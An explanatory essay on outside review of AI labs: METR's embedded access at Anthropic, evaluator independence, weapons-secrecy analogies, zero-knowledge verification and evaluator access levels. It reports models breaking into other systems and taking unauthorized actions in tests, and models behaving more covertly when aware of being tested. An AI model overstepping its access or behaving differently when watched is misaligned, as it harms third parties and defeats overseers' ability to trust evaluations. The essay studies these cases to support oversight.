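A lab's public statement can be true and still omit important detail, as one redacted figure shows. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. METR, which could read the private version of the same risk report, calculated from its figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

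At a speedup of 1.97, a team does in one year what would otherwise take 1.97 years, about eleven days' less research than at a speedup of 2. But "not yet by a factor of 2" would also be true of a speedup of 1.2, which would gain the team only about ten weeks of research a year. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The private version also expressed less certainty than the public one. Anthropic's authors thought their estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is a fair reason not to announce that they had reached a factor of 2. But they also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company could have published a range with both caveats, and a rival would have learned almost nothing from it about how to do research faster.

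The figure of 1.97 and METR's own "about twice as fast" are based on different comparisons. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR compared the pace of improvement in 2026 with the pace in earlier years, and part of that difference had causes other than AI. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, that guess implies that added AI help supplied 0.8 of the increase and that the pace without it would have been 1.2. The added help would then have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The total effect of AI would be larger, since researchers already had some help from it in the earlier years.

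Employees' impressions are a poor guide to any of these quantities. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. A researcher who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait for computers to run them, and may learn nothing from the results.

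The exact number matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the new assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company now appeared to have crossed it. Someone who had read only the public August report would have had little reason to suspect this.

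### A desk inside the company

On October 15, two weeks before the research on acceleration ended, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

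Anthropic gave its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but it says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, for the same two reasons it gives for redacting its risk reports. Evaluators can examine the withheld material and publish evidence and conclusions instead. Anthropic had also promised outside assessment in a September essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and in a White House accord that other companies signed.

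The access should help with problems that a short visit cannot solve. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and follow decisions about how to build and use it. They might therefore notice a warning that managers ignored or a safety check that staff skipped near a deadline, whereas an evaluator who receives a finished report can ask only about what is in it.

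Anthropic also gave up the right to veto publication, according to the Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). The company can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, without revealing what was redacted.

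The November assessment came out three weeks after this announcement, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it. The new terms should allow fewer cuts, though how many fewer depends on how broadly the company reads its categories. It could, for example, count many details as "model architecture".

Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter to a good review, along with access. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

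### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) objects to the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove.

The charge that METR is too close to AI companies begins with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some lab employees. Gyges writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result.

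Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR does not take payment from labs for its assessments, but it accepts free use of their models. In the August investigation, it used about $400,000 worth of credits from OpenAI. Gyges adds that METR received $10 million through a program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That program got its money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that the foundation intended the money for METR from the start, but says he can't prove it.

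METR's published findings are the best evidence against the suggestion that it goes easy on Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions. The October and November reviews were also critical. METR could still have softened its criticism, but an organization that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish these findings.

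The free credits are also less like a fee than Gyges suggests. METR needs to run the models to study them, and it spent much of its allowance in August using AI to read OpenAI's records. Still, a lab can make the next investigation slower or more expensive by cutting off the credits.

The objection that METR is too small is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions well, but they cannot watch everything. METR staff have argued that labs' reluctance to share information limits outside review more than METR's size does. That was probably true when evaluators had only an access key and a few weeks, but the argument is less convincing now that Anthropic has opened its offices to them.

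Gyges treats Anthropic's ability to ask METR to leave as his least important point, but it may be his strongest. The nuclear safety board can cite a law when the Energy Department refuses it documents, while METR has only an agreement. In a footnote in August, METR's investigators admitted that this kind of dependence had affected their work. They had worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this had "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions and praised OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data than it had first offered.

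Few organizations would have volunteered this, and METR's candor is a reason to trust it. But readers cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical, or which cuts METR would have opposed, if it were more independent of the labs. The problem would remain even if METR's employees had no friends at the labs, because any evaluator that depends on a lab's invitation has a reason to protect its chance of being invited again.

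A paid evaluator has other conflicts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for embedded evaluation, although Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's requirements for evaluators include financial independence. Accenture has no obvious social ties to Anthropic, but it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, so Accenture could provide the staff that METR lacks.

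Anthropic published its new terms a month after Gyges wrote. They remove the veto, which was one of his worries, but do not give METR a right to stay. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, one of the August investigators, argues for relying less on any evaluator's judgment.

### METR's two near misses

Each organization that holds a lab's secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. This is a better reason for labs to limit the number of evaluators than fear of criticism.

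In a security update, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March 2026, someone stole one of its access keys and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed the internet-facing parts of its network and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake, but failed. METR investigated with security consultants and believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. It called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

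The stolen key worked only for public models, so it gave the thief the same access as any paying customer. A key to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards would have been much more dangerous, because the thief could have used it to plan attacks that the public version would refuse to help with. METR's private report to OpenAI, which included a hundred or so passages of raw reasoning, would also have been worth stealing.

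The risk of losing a secret grows with the number of organizations, and even a careful evaluator adds to it. Suppose that each organization has a 2 percent chance per year of losing a serious secret, a made-up figure, and that their failures are unrelated. With five organizations, the chance that at least one loses a secret in a given year is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10 percent.

How much outside review adds to the risk of a leak depends on where the secrets are kept. Six evaluators who read files on Anthropic's laptops, inside Anthropic's network, add little to the risk that its thousands of employees already pose. If Anthropic sent the same files to METR, it would also have to rely on the security of METR's servers. Employee-like access may therefore be safer for the lab than the older practice of sending out documents, even though the evaluators see more. But it also means they work on machines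 the lab controls.

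## How far does the comparison between weapons secrecy and AI labs hold?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, thinks AI companies could repeat one of the Manhattan Project's worst practices by letting a handful of insiders judge a danger to everyone. He argued this in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task.

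### Kokotajlo's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. A company that trains AGI will probably keep it secret for some months, because its leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.
2. Only a few dozen people will have the job of working out whether the system is safe. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which of their concerns to act on.
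3. Those in charge will turn away most outside experts, since each one might leak the secret.
4. So few people, working in a hurry, will probably miss a serious fault, especially if the AI tries to hide it.
5. The Chinese government will find out about the project anyway, so secrecy will mainly keep the American public in the dark.

Kokotajlo concludes that training AGI in secret would be unsafe. He also considers it unethical, because even if the system did exactly what its makers wanted, it would give a tiny group unprecedented power over everyone else.

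He used to think that openness was more dangerous than secrecy. He reasoned that if labs announced their progress, rivals would race harder, and one that cut corners on safety might win. He now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can either way. He would still keep model weights away from terrorists, but he wants the public to know what the newest systems can do. He also wants outside scientists to study those systems and criticize the labs' arguments that the systems are safe. He says he is not confident in any of this.

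An episode from the war supports his change of mind. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts that American physicists knew very little about the German program and feared it might poison Allied food with radioactive material. Their ignorance encouraged dangerous work, and by mid-1943 some of them were studying how to make such a poison.

The claim that rivals will find out anyway is more convincing for China than for other American companies. A small competitor has no spy agency, and it could learn a lot if a leading lab published its internal test scores. Labs have been somewhat more open than Kokotajlo feared. Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased model and gave six METR employees desks in its offices. But it did both voluntarily, and six evaluators do little to change his picture of a few dozen people making the judgments.

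### The case for locking down the labs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI companies protected their most important secrets no better than an ordinary startup would. He wanted data centers with no outside connections, researchers with security clearances working in secure rooms, "rigid information siloing", and limits on employees' freedom to leave. He thought only dozens of people at a lab needed to know the details of a given breakthrough, and that only the government could provide this level of protection, partly because it can threaten leakers with prison.

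Aschenbrenner presents secrecy as a way to make AI safer. He argues that if the United States led by a year or two, rather than a month or two, its labs would have time to stop and fix a dangerous system.

In one respect, his argument is stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. By October 1945 Soviet spies had delivered a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but the Soviet Union needed almost four more years to build and test one. Most of the work was in producing fissile material. By Ord's figures, Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that produced it, took about 80 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Someone who steals model weights has the finished product and needs only computers to run it.

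Aschenbrenner's historical example is weaker. He credits secrecy about graphite with leading the German program down a "decisive wrong path". Ord also counts this as a probable success for secrecy, but notes that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in a prominent American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. They might have overlooked an American paper too.

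Ord also doubts that secrecy can protect a long lead. He estimates that even a lab as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years. He therefore advises developers to work on safety while they build the technology, since they may not get extra time at the end. He admits that the Soviet Union had unusual help from sympathizers abroad, so other spies might be less successful.

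Newer proposals argue for tighter security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines how the United States could set up and secure such a project, drawing on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators and lab executives. In a talk titled *Security*, a leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force described it as a group of about 40 people from across the industry. The group wants American labs to be able to adopt the highest level of protection, meant to withstand the most capable governments, within three years.

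*Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that such protection would greatly slow safety research, along with the rest of a lab's work. Aschenbrenner accepts some delay, but he says little in his chapter about who would check the safety of a system under that protection.

### Checking a calculation in secret

The wartime question of whether a bomb could ignite the air is the closest parallel to the situation Kokotajlo describes. Historians disagree about how well the physicists handled it. Ord credits them with taking the danger seriously, but he objects that no outsider reviewed the calculations, that the physicists wanted the bomb to work, and that a handful of people from one country had no right to decide for everyone.

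*Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project* defends the physicists. They reviewed the calculations together, and Hans Bethe told an interviewer that he had been completely certain of the result. They were right, but experts can be just as certain when they are wrong. Before the 1954 hydrogen bomb test at Bikini, Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium, lithium-7, would contribute nothing to the explosion. It contributed more than the lithium they were counting on, which is why the bomb was so much more powerful than they had expected. Ord points out that these scientists had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about the physics than the 1942 group had.

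He suggests two precautions that the project could have taken without sharing its secrets with anyone new. Its leaders could have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead, and another to study the problem without seeing the existing answer. An AI lab could do the same, though in either case both teams would still work for the people who wanted to proceed.

Ord also warns against assuming that AI will follow the same course as the bomb. He wrote in 2022 that the world was not on the brink of total war, that the new technologies were not weapons, and that companies, rather than competing governments, might develop them.

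### Where the likeness is closest

The comparison is strongest for a lab's internal use of its own models, before anyone outside is affected. The lab, like the operator of a weapons plant, produces the evidence about the danger, decides who may see it, and judges whether the danger is acceptable. The public cannot inspect an AI agent that writes a lab's code, just as people living near Mayak could not inspect its tanks. Labs can also have mixed motives for secrecy, as the Atomic Energy Commission did, because withholding a fact for security can also keep it out of a lawsuit.

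The comparison is much weaker for penalties, since lab employees who talk mostly risk their jobs or a lawsuit rather than prison. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner left OpenAI and published long arguments about how labs should handle secrets, with Kokotajlo favoring more openness and Aschenbrenner less. No Manhattan Project scientist could have done that in 1944. Edward Condon resigned from Los Alamos but could not tell the public why.

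A lab's secrets are also not "born classified" by law, as atomic secrets are. If a university researcher independently finds a way to make AI agents evade their monitors, a lab that already knew about it has no general power to stop her from publishing, because confidentiality agreements bind only the people who sign them.

### Other labs and released models

The United States had one bomb project during the Second World War, but several companies now train frontier models. Their staff have the skills and equipment to recognize each other's mistakes. In the same way, British scientists in the wartime exchange corrected an American misunderstanding about how a uranium bomb would work, and the Americans later corrected the British measurement of graphite.

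AI labs have corrected each other less directly. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The contractor that ran the test said it had made the same type of setup error that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Any lab that read Anthropic's report knew what to look for in its own records, though the report may not have prompted Meta's disclosure. But labs do not have to share such warnings, and competitors that use similar methods may overlook the same fault.

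Released models have no counterpart in the weapons programs. Anyone with an account can question a public model, repeat the test and publish the answers, which the public could not do with a warhead. Such testing makes it hard for a lab to hide a common fault in a product for long. But customers do not see the model's full reasoning, and the version they test may behave differently from the one employees use.

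The government can also reduce the number of people who test a model by restricting access to it, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Brennan Center (2026) called the Fable 5 restrictions "chaotic". According to PYMNTS, officials pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Both restrictions may have made misuse less likely, but they also excluded people who might have found faults.

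### Does AI leave fallout?

Scientists could study bomb tests from a distance because the explosions spread physical evidence that governments could not recover. Some AI failures also leave evidence outside the lab. When a model breaks into a computer system, the victim may have a log of the commands it ran, the files it copied and when. In July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing software. GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its rules, so this case has a second source besides the institute.

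Logs are harder to interpret than fallout, though. The Oak Ridge ecologists worked out from the mix of radioactive substances what kind of waste had escaped in the Urals, and fallout from a bomb is hard to mistake for anything natural. An AI agent can send the same commands as a human hacker, so a log may not show that an AI was involved, let alone which one or why. Owners can also delete logs, and logs are useful only if someone reads them. The Australian government learned of the Medicare break-in only from OpenAI.

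When a lab uses a model only internally, that use may leave no trace outside the lab. Suppose the model does careless work on a safety test and nobody at the lab notices. No other company has a log of the work, and no customer gets a strange answer. If the lab trains a later model on the flawed results, the public might eventually see odd behavior but would have little chance of tracing it to the test.

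Outsiders may still find indirect signs that a lab is working on something important. According to Ord, Soviet scientists guessed in 1940 that the United States was working on a bomb because prominent physicists had begun to disappear from the journals. A lab might similarly stop publishing, or build data centers much larger than its customers seem to need. Outsiders could detect a secret project from these signs, but they couldn't tell whether its safety tests were any good. A data center looks much the same in a satellite image whether its computers are serving customers or training a dangerous system. Outside reviewers need access to assess this kind of hazard, as they did for the plutonium building at Los Alamos.

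### If the work became classified

Most of these differences exist because private companies develop frontier AI, and that could change. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry, to make Anthropic change its terms of service, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk but did not take over the company.

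A fully classified project would probably change each point of the comparison.

| | Private lab in December 2026 | Classified government project |
|---|---|---|
| **Penalty for disclosure** | Usually dismissal or a lawsuit | Possibly prison |
| **Employees who leave** | May criticize the lab but not reveal confidential details | Must keep classified facts secret for life |
| **Public testing** | Anyone can test most released models | The best models might never be released |
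| **Other labs** | Can compare a rival's disclosures with their own experience | Could do so only if officials cleared them |
| **Traces outside** | Victims can publish their logs | Victims could still do so, but officials might refuse to confirm the cause |
| **Outside evaluators** | Come at the lab's invitation | Need clearances, but could have a legal right to enter |

The last row shows that classification could improve one part of review, the reviewers' access to information. Congress could give a safety board the right to see everything, a right METR does not have at any lab. The nuclear board's experience in 2026 suggests, however, that agencies may resist such a law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes protected channels for dissent and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. These would have helped Szilard, but a project would still need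 reviewers who do not answer to it.

Kokotajlo expects companies to bring in the White House to protect their secret projects from whistleblowers. A whistleblower might get a project shut down if the president doesn't know about it, but if he has already approved it, he may see the whistleblower as a traitor.

The United States has classified part of how it judges AI labs' models, though not the labs' own work. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

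Officials agreed on the details with leading companies in August but did not publish them. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the text, the list of trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal discussions.

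Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and some might help a hacker. The government's explanation of its legal authority would be of much less obvious use to an attacker. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* points out that the order does not require any unclassified report to Congress, so independent researchers cannot tell where officials set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. Semafor's milder explanation is that officials may not have worked out much of a method to hide.

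The framework may at least cover internal use, which most laws on AI barely address. According to Nolan, a lab's employees would have only limited access to a model while the government reviews it. That could reduce the risk from internal use for up to a month, but it might also keep the people who know the model best from looking for its faults.

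## How could more people review hazards without spreading the secrets?

Most of the reviewers described so far had to see a secret before they could judge it, and each was one more person who might leak it. Arms control inspectors face an extreme form of this problem. An inspector who wants to confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads rather than dummies would ideally look inside them, but what she saw could teach her how to build one.

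### Checking a warhead without seeing it

The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a machine that measures the warhead, hides the measurements and shows only a green or red light. Neither side can easily trust it, because the warhead's owner (the host) fears that the machine stores data, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green. In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed an inspection that never measures the secret, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. They developed the idea in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014).

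A *zero-knowledge proof* is a technique from cryptography for convincing someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Glaser and colleagues illustrate it with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large, random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags must have matched, but Bob cannot work out what was in them because he never saw the starting number. If Alice rigs one pair, the chance that Bob leaves it for last is only one in ten.

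In a warhead inspection, neutrons replace the marbles. The host shines a neutron beam through the item onto a bank of detectors, which count the neutrons that get through. He has secretly preloaded each detector with enough counts that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total.

Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000. A detector behind one part of a genuine warhead would register 600 neutrons, so the host preloads it with 400. Another detector, behind a denser part, would register only 250, so he preloads it with 750. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector reads about 1,000 on both detectors, which she could have predicted before she arrived. If the host has replaced some material and the first detector registers 700 neutrons, she reads 1,100 on that detector.

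Neutron counts vary at random, typically by about the square root of the expected number, or about 32 for an expected count of 1,000. A genuine item would therefore reach 1,100 on a given detector only about once in a thousand tries. But the variation could reveal the secret if the preload were exactly 400 every time. Only the other 600 counts would then vary, by about 24, and an inspector who saw many readings could work out the secret from that spread. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preload as well, so that it also varies at random. The total then varies by about 32 however the 1,000 is divided.

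A dishonest host could preload a detector with 300 so that his fake warhead reads 1,000. To guard against this, the inspector also tests a trusted reference warhead and randomly assigns a set of detectors to each item. If the host has prepared one honest set and one dishonest set, he has an even chance of getting the match he wants. Otherwise the fake reads 1,100 and the reference warhead reads 900. His chance of escaping detection for five rounds is (1/2)^5, or about 3 percent. In slides for a talk at Los Alamos, Glaser (2015) gave the inspector's confidence after five rounds as 95 percent. A host who gets caught also reveals something about his real warhead, because the readings show how it differs from the fake. Glaser described this risk as a built-in deterrent in an interview with Davinroy, in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*.

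Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested the method on metal cubes under an aluminum hood. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. With a matching item, the readings scattered around the expected total of about 1,191. The researchers could easily tell when someone had swapped the cubes from left to right, or added or removed a steel cube. Replacing one steel cube with aluminum was harder to detect. The readings from an identical item would deviate this much about once in 77 tests, so an inspector would want to repeat the measurement.

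A newer system replaces digital chips with about 500 ordinary electronic parts, which inspectors could X-ray one by one. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used it to distinguish highly enriched uranium plates from depleted ones. These are still laboratory demonstrations, and no arms control treaty has used them. New START, which limited American and Russian deployed strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

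The reference warhead is the weakest point, because if it is fake, every matching fake will pass. Inspectors might take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen missile, but *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) treats the problem as unsolved, partly because a full solution would require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

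The method also tests only what both sides agreed on beforehand, which is whether two objects match. Two identical warheads can both be unsafe. At Oak Ridge, Segrè and Feynman found dangers that nobody had asked them to confirm, and a reviewer who sees only a zero-knowledge proof can't make such discoveries.

### Proving which AI model gave an answer

Whether a particular AI model produced a particular answer is a question narrow enough for this kind of proof. It matters because an evaluator's test results mean little if the lab later runs a different version.

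In October 2026 Anthropic reported in its safety roadmap that it had built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights. The company now prefers to call the project "inference verification" (inference is the running of a trained model) rather than "provable inference", because it thinks several methods could provide the assurance it wants. While building the prototype, Anthropic began digitally signing all the text its models process internally, and this caught one rare, harmless glitch. The system mainly helps the company detect tampering, and the roadmap does not describe a way for outsiders to run the check.

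*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system built for outsiders. An AI company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model. Nobody can read the model from the commitment, and the company cannot later change what it committed to. After the model answers, the company's computers produce a proof based on random checks of the computation. A customer can verify the proof on an ordinary computer in about a hundredth of a second.

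Producing the proof is much slower, taking about 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with about 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards. Song also has yet to prove that this version of the system hides everything it should. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. A stricter standard takes many more checks because a random check misses the fault half the time when half of the pieces are faulty, but nine times out of ten when only a tenth are. Lowering the limit on skipped computation to a tenth raises the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the work by a factor of about 6.6.

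*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes similar proofs for training. Such a proof could, for example, confirm how much computing a lab used without revealing how it trained the model.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes several other ways to check what a data center is doing. Some chips can confirm which software they are running, but users then have to trust the chipmaker. An inspector can recompute a sample of answers if the lab can make its models give the same output each time they receive the same input. Sensors can measure a data center's power use, which gives only a rough picture of the work inside and so reveals few commercial secrets. According to the summary, many of these methods are not ready for use at scale.

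Even a perfect proof of this kind would only show which model produced an answer. It could show that employees use the same version that evaluators tested, but not whether that version is safe.

### How much should an evaluator see?

Most questions about hazards are too open-ended for a proof, so somebody has to inspect the secret material. The European Union's code of practice calls for labs to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define "appropriate". Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest three access levels, AL1 to AL3, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

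At AL1, or *black-box* access, evaluators send a model tasks and read its answers, and may also see its chain of thought. They get only basic information about how the lab built and tested it. At AL2, or *grey-box* access, they can also see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, observe some of its internal activity, and train it further on their own data. At AL3, or *white-box* access, they can examine and alter all of the model's internal activity, and get detailed information about the training data and safeguards.

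Deeper access to a model makes it easier for evaluators to find dangerous abilities that it does not show in ordinary use, but it also exposes more secrets. Evaluators may be able to work out a model's size from its next-word probabilities alone, and full access could help them reconstruct parts of the model. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled connection or on site.

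Evaluators also need time. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but according to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only a week.

The best evidence for giving evaluators deeper access comes from models that recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages about being in a test from the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. An evaluator who could only send questions and read answers could not have run this experiment.

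Reading the chain of thought may not be enough either. In the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic found unstated signs of test awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent in what the model wrote. Apollo Research therefore asks labs to give outside evaluators the same kinds of access as their own staff, unless a lab can show that an alternative works as well. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such a rule, but the o3 result is a good argument for it.

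Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, look at the same problem from the security side. They led a taskforce at RUSI, a British defense institute, which consulted 39 experts and had support from Google. Their report lists seven risks of giving evaluators access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen passwords or keys, and access that continues after it should have ended. It rates how serious each risk is for different kinds of access, so that a lab can choose precautions to suit the work. In March 2026, for example, someone stole METR's access key. A key that expired quickly or worked only from certain computers would have been less useful to the thief.

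Hurel and colleagues recommend need to know, the rule Groves used to keep people out, as one of the conditions for letting evaluators in. If the lab alone decides what an evaluator needs to know, it may share only enough to answer the questions the lab expects, as the colonel at Oak Ridge wanted to do with the plant's staff.

Access to a model also reveals little about the company that runs it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify.

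| | How long it takes | What auditors examine | What they might still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | Weeks to a few months | One AI system and a few internal documents | Undisclosed models; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 | Already piloted |
| **AAL-2** | Months | Several systems, internal records and interviews with staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
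| **AAL-3** | Years | Any system or decision, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with enough investment |
| **AAL-4** | Continuous | All of this plus the hardware, with surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with enough investment |

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one model can still lead to wrong conclusions about the company. Auditors who found a lab's public product safe could miss a riskier model that only employees use, such as Anthropic's Model 2. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had some features of AAL-2 but covered only one question.

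Evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as their test questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try out software that runs the tests inside a sealed part of a computer chip, so neither side sees the other's material. So far they have used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

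However much evaluators see, everyone else usually gets only their conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks conclusions alone are a poor basis for safety standards, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Labs' claims about this risk are often too vague to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can.

1. **Labs could learn from each other.** Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so researchers read other labs' public reports to see how they train and monitor their models. These reports rarely contain enough detail for anyone to copy a method and find out whether it works.
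2. **Outside scientists could join the debate.** They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they gain less than lab employees do from moving fast. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a different balance between safety and speed.
3. **People could judge the evaluators.** If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, a careful investigation looks much like a careless one. Publishing the evidence would make it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

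The history of the Urals accident supports her third point. Outsiders could check and correct Medvedev's argument only because he had worked from published papers.

The labs mainly object that such evidence could help rivals and attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, wrote in a report on outside assessments that exact replication may be impossible when it would expose a company's intellectual property. It also warned that detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them. Anthropic gives similar reasons for removing passages from its public safety roadmap, although all its full-time employees can read the unredacted version.

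This objection is much stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others. A description of how a lab trains its best agents could save a competitor months, and an attacker can immediately use a question that gets past a filter. But if a lab reports that its monitoring system missed 5 percent of the harmful actions staff had planted as a test, a competitor learns mainly whether the system is worth copying, which is what Cotra wants competitors to learn. An attacker learns that the system is imperfect, but not how to fool it. If the lab also listed which actions the system missed, it would have reason to fix those gaps before publishing.

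Some evidence about hazards is hard to separate from the secrets. One example is the material on research speed that Anthropic cut from METR's November assessment. In such cases the public may have to settle for a summary while a government body receives the full evidence.

METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in is a partial trial of Cotra's approach. It included an appendix on methods but not the investigators' code or the instructions they gave their AI assistants. Cotra told careful readers that their interpretation would be "about as good as mine". That is a high standard, because OpenAI limited the number of direct quotations in the report and readers still have to assume that METR chose its examples fairly.

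### Investigations that a lab cannot decline

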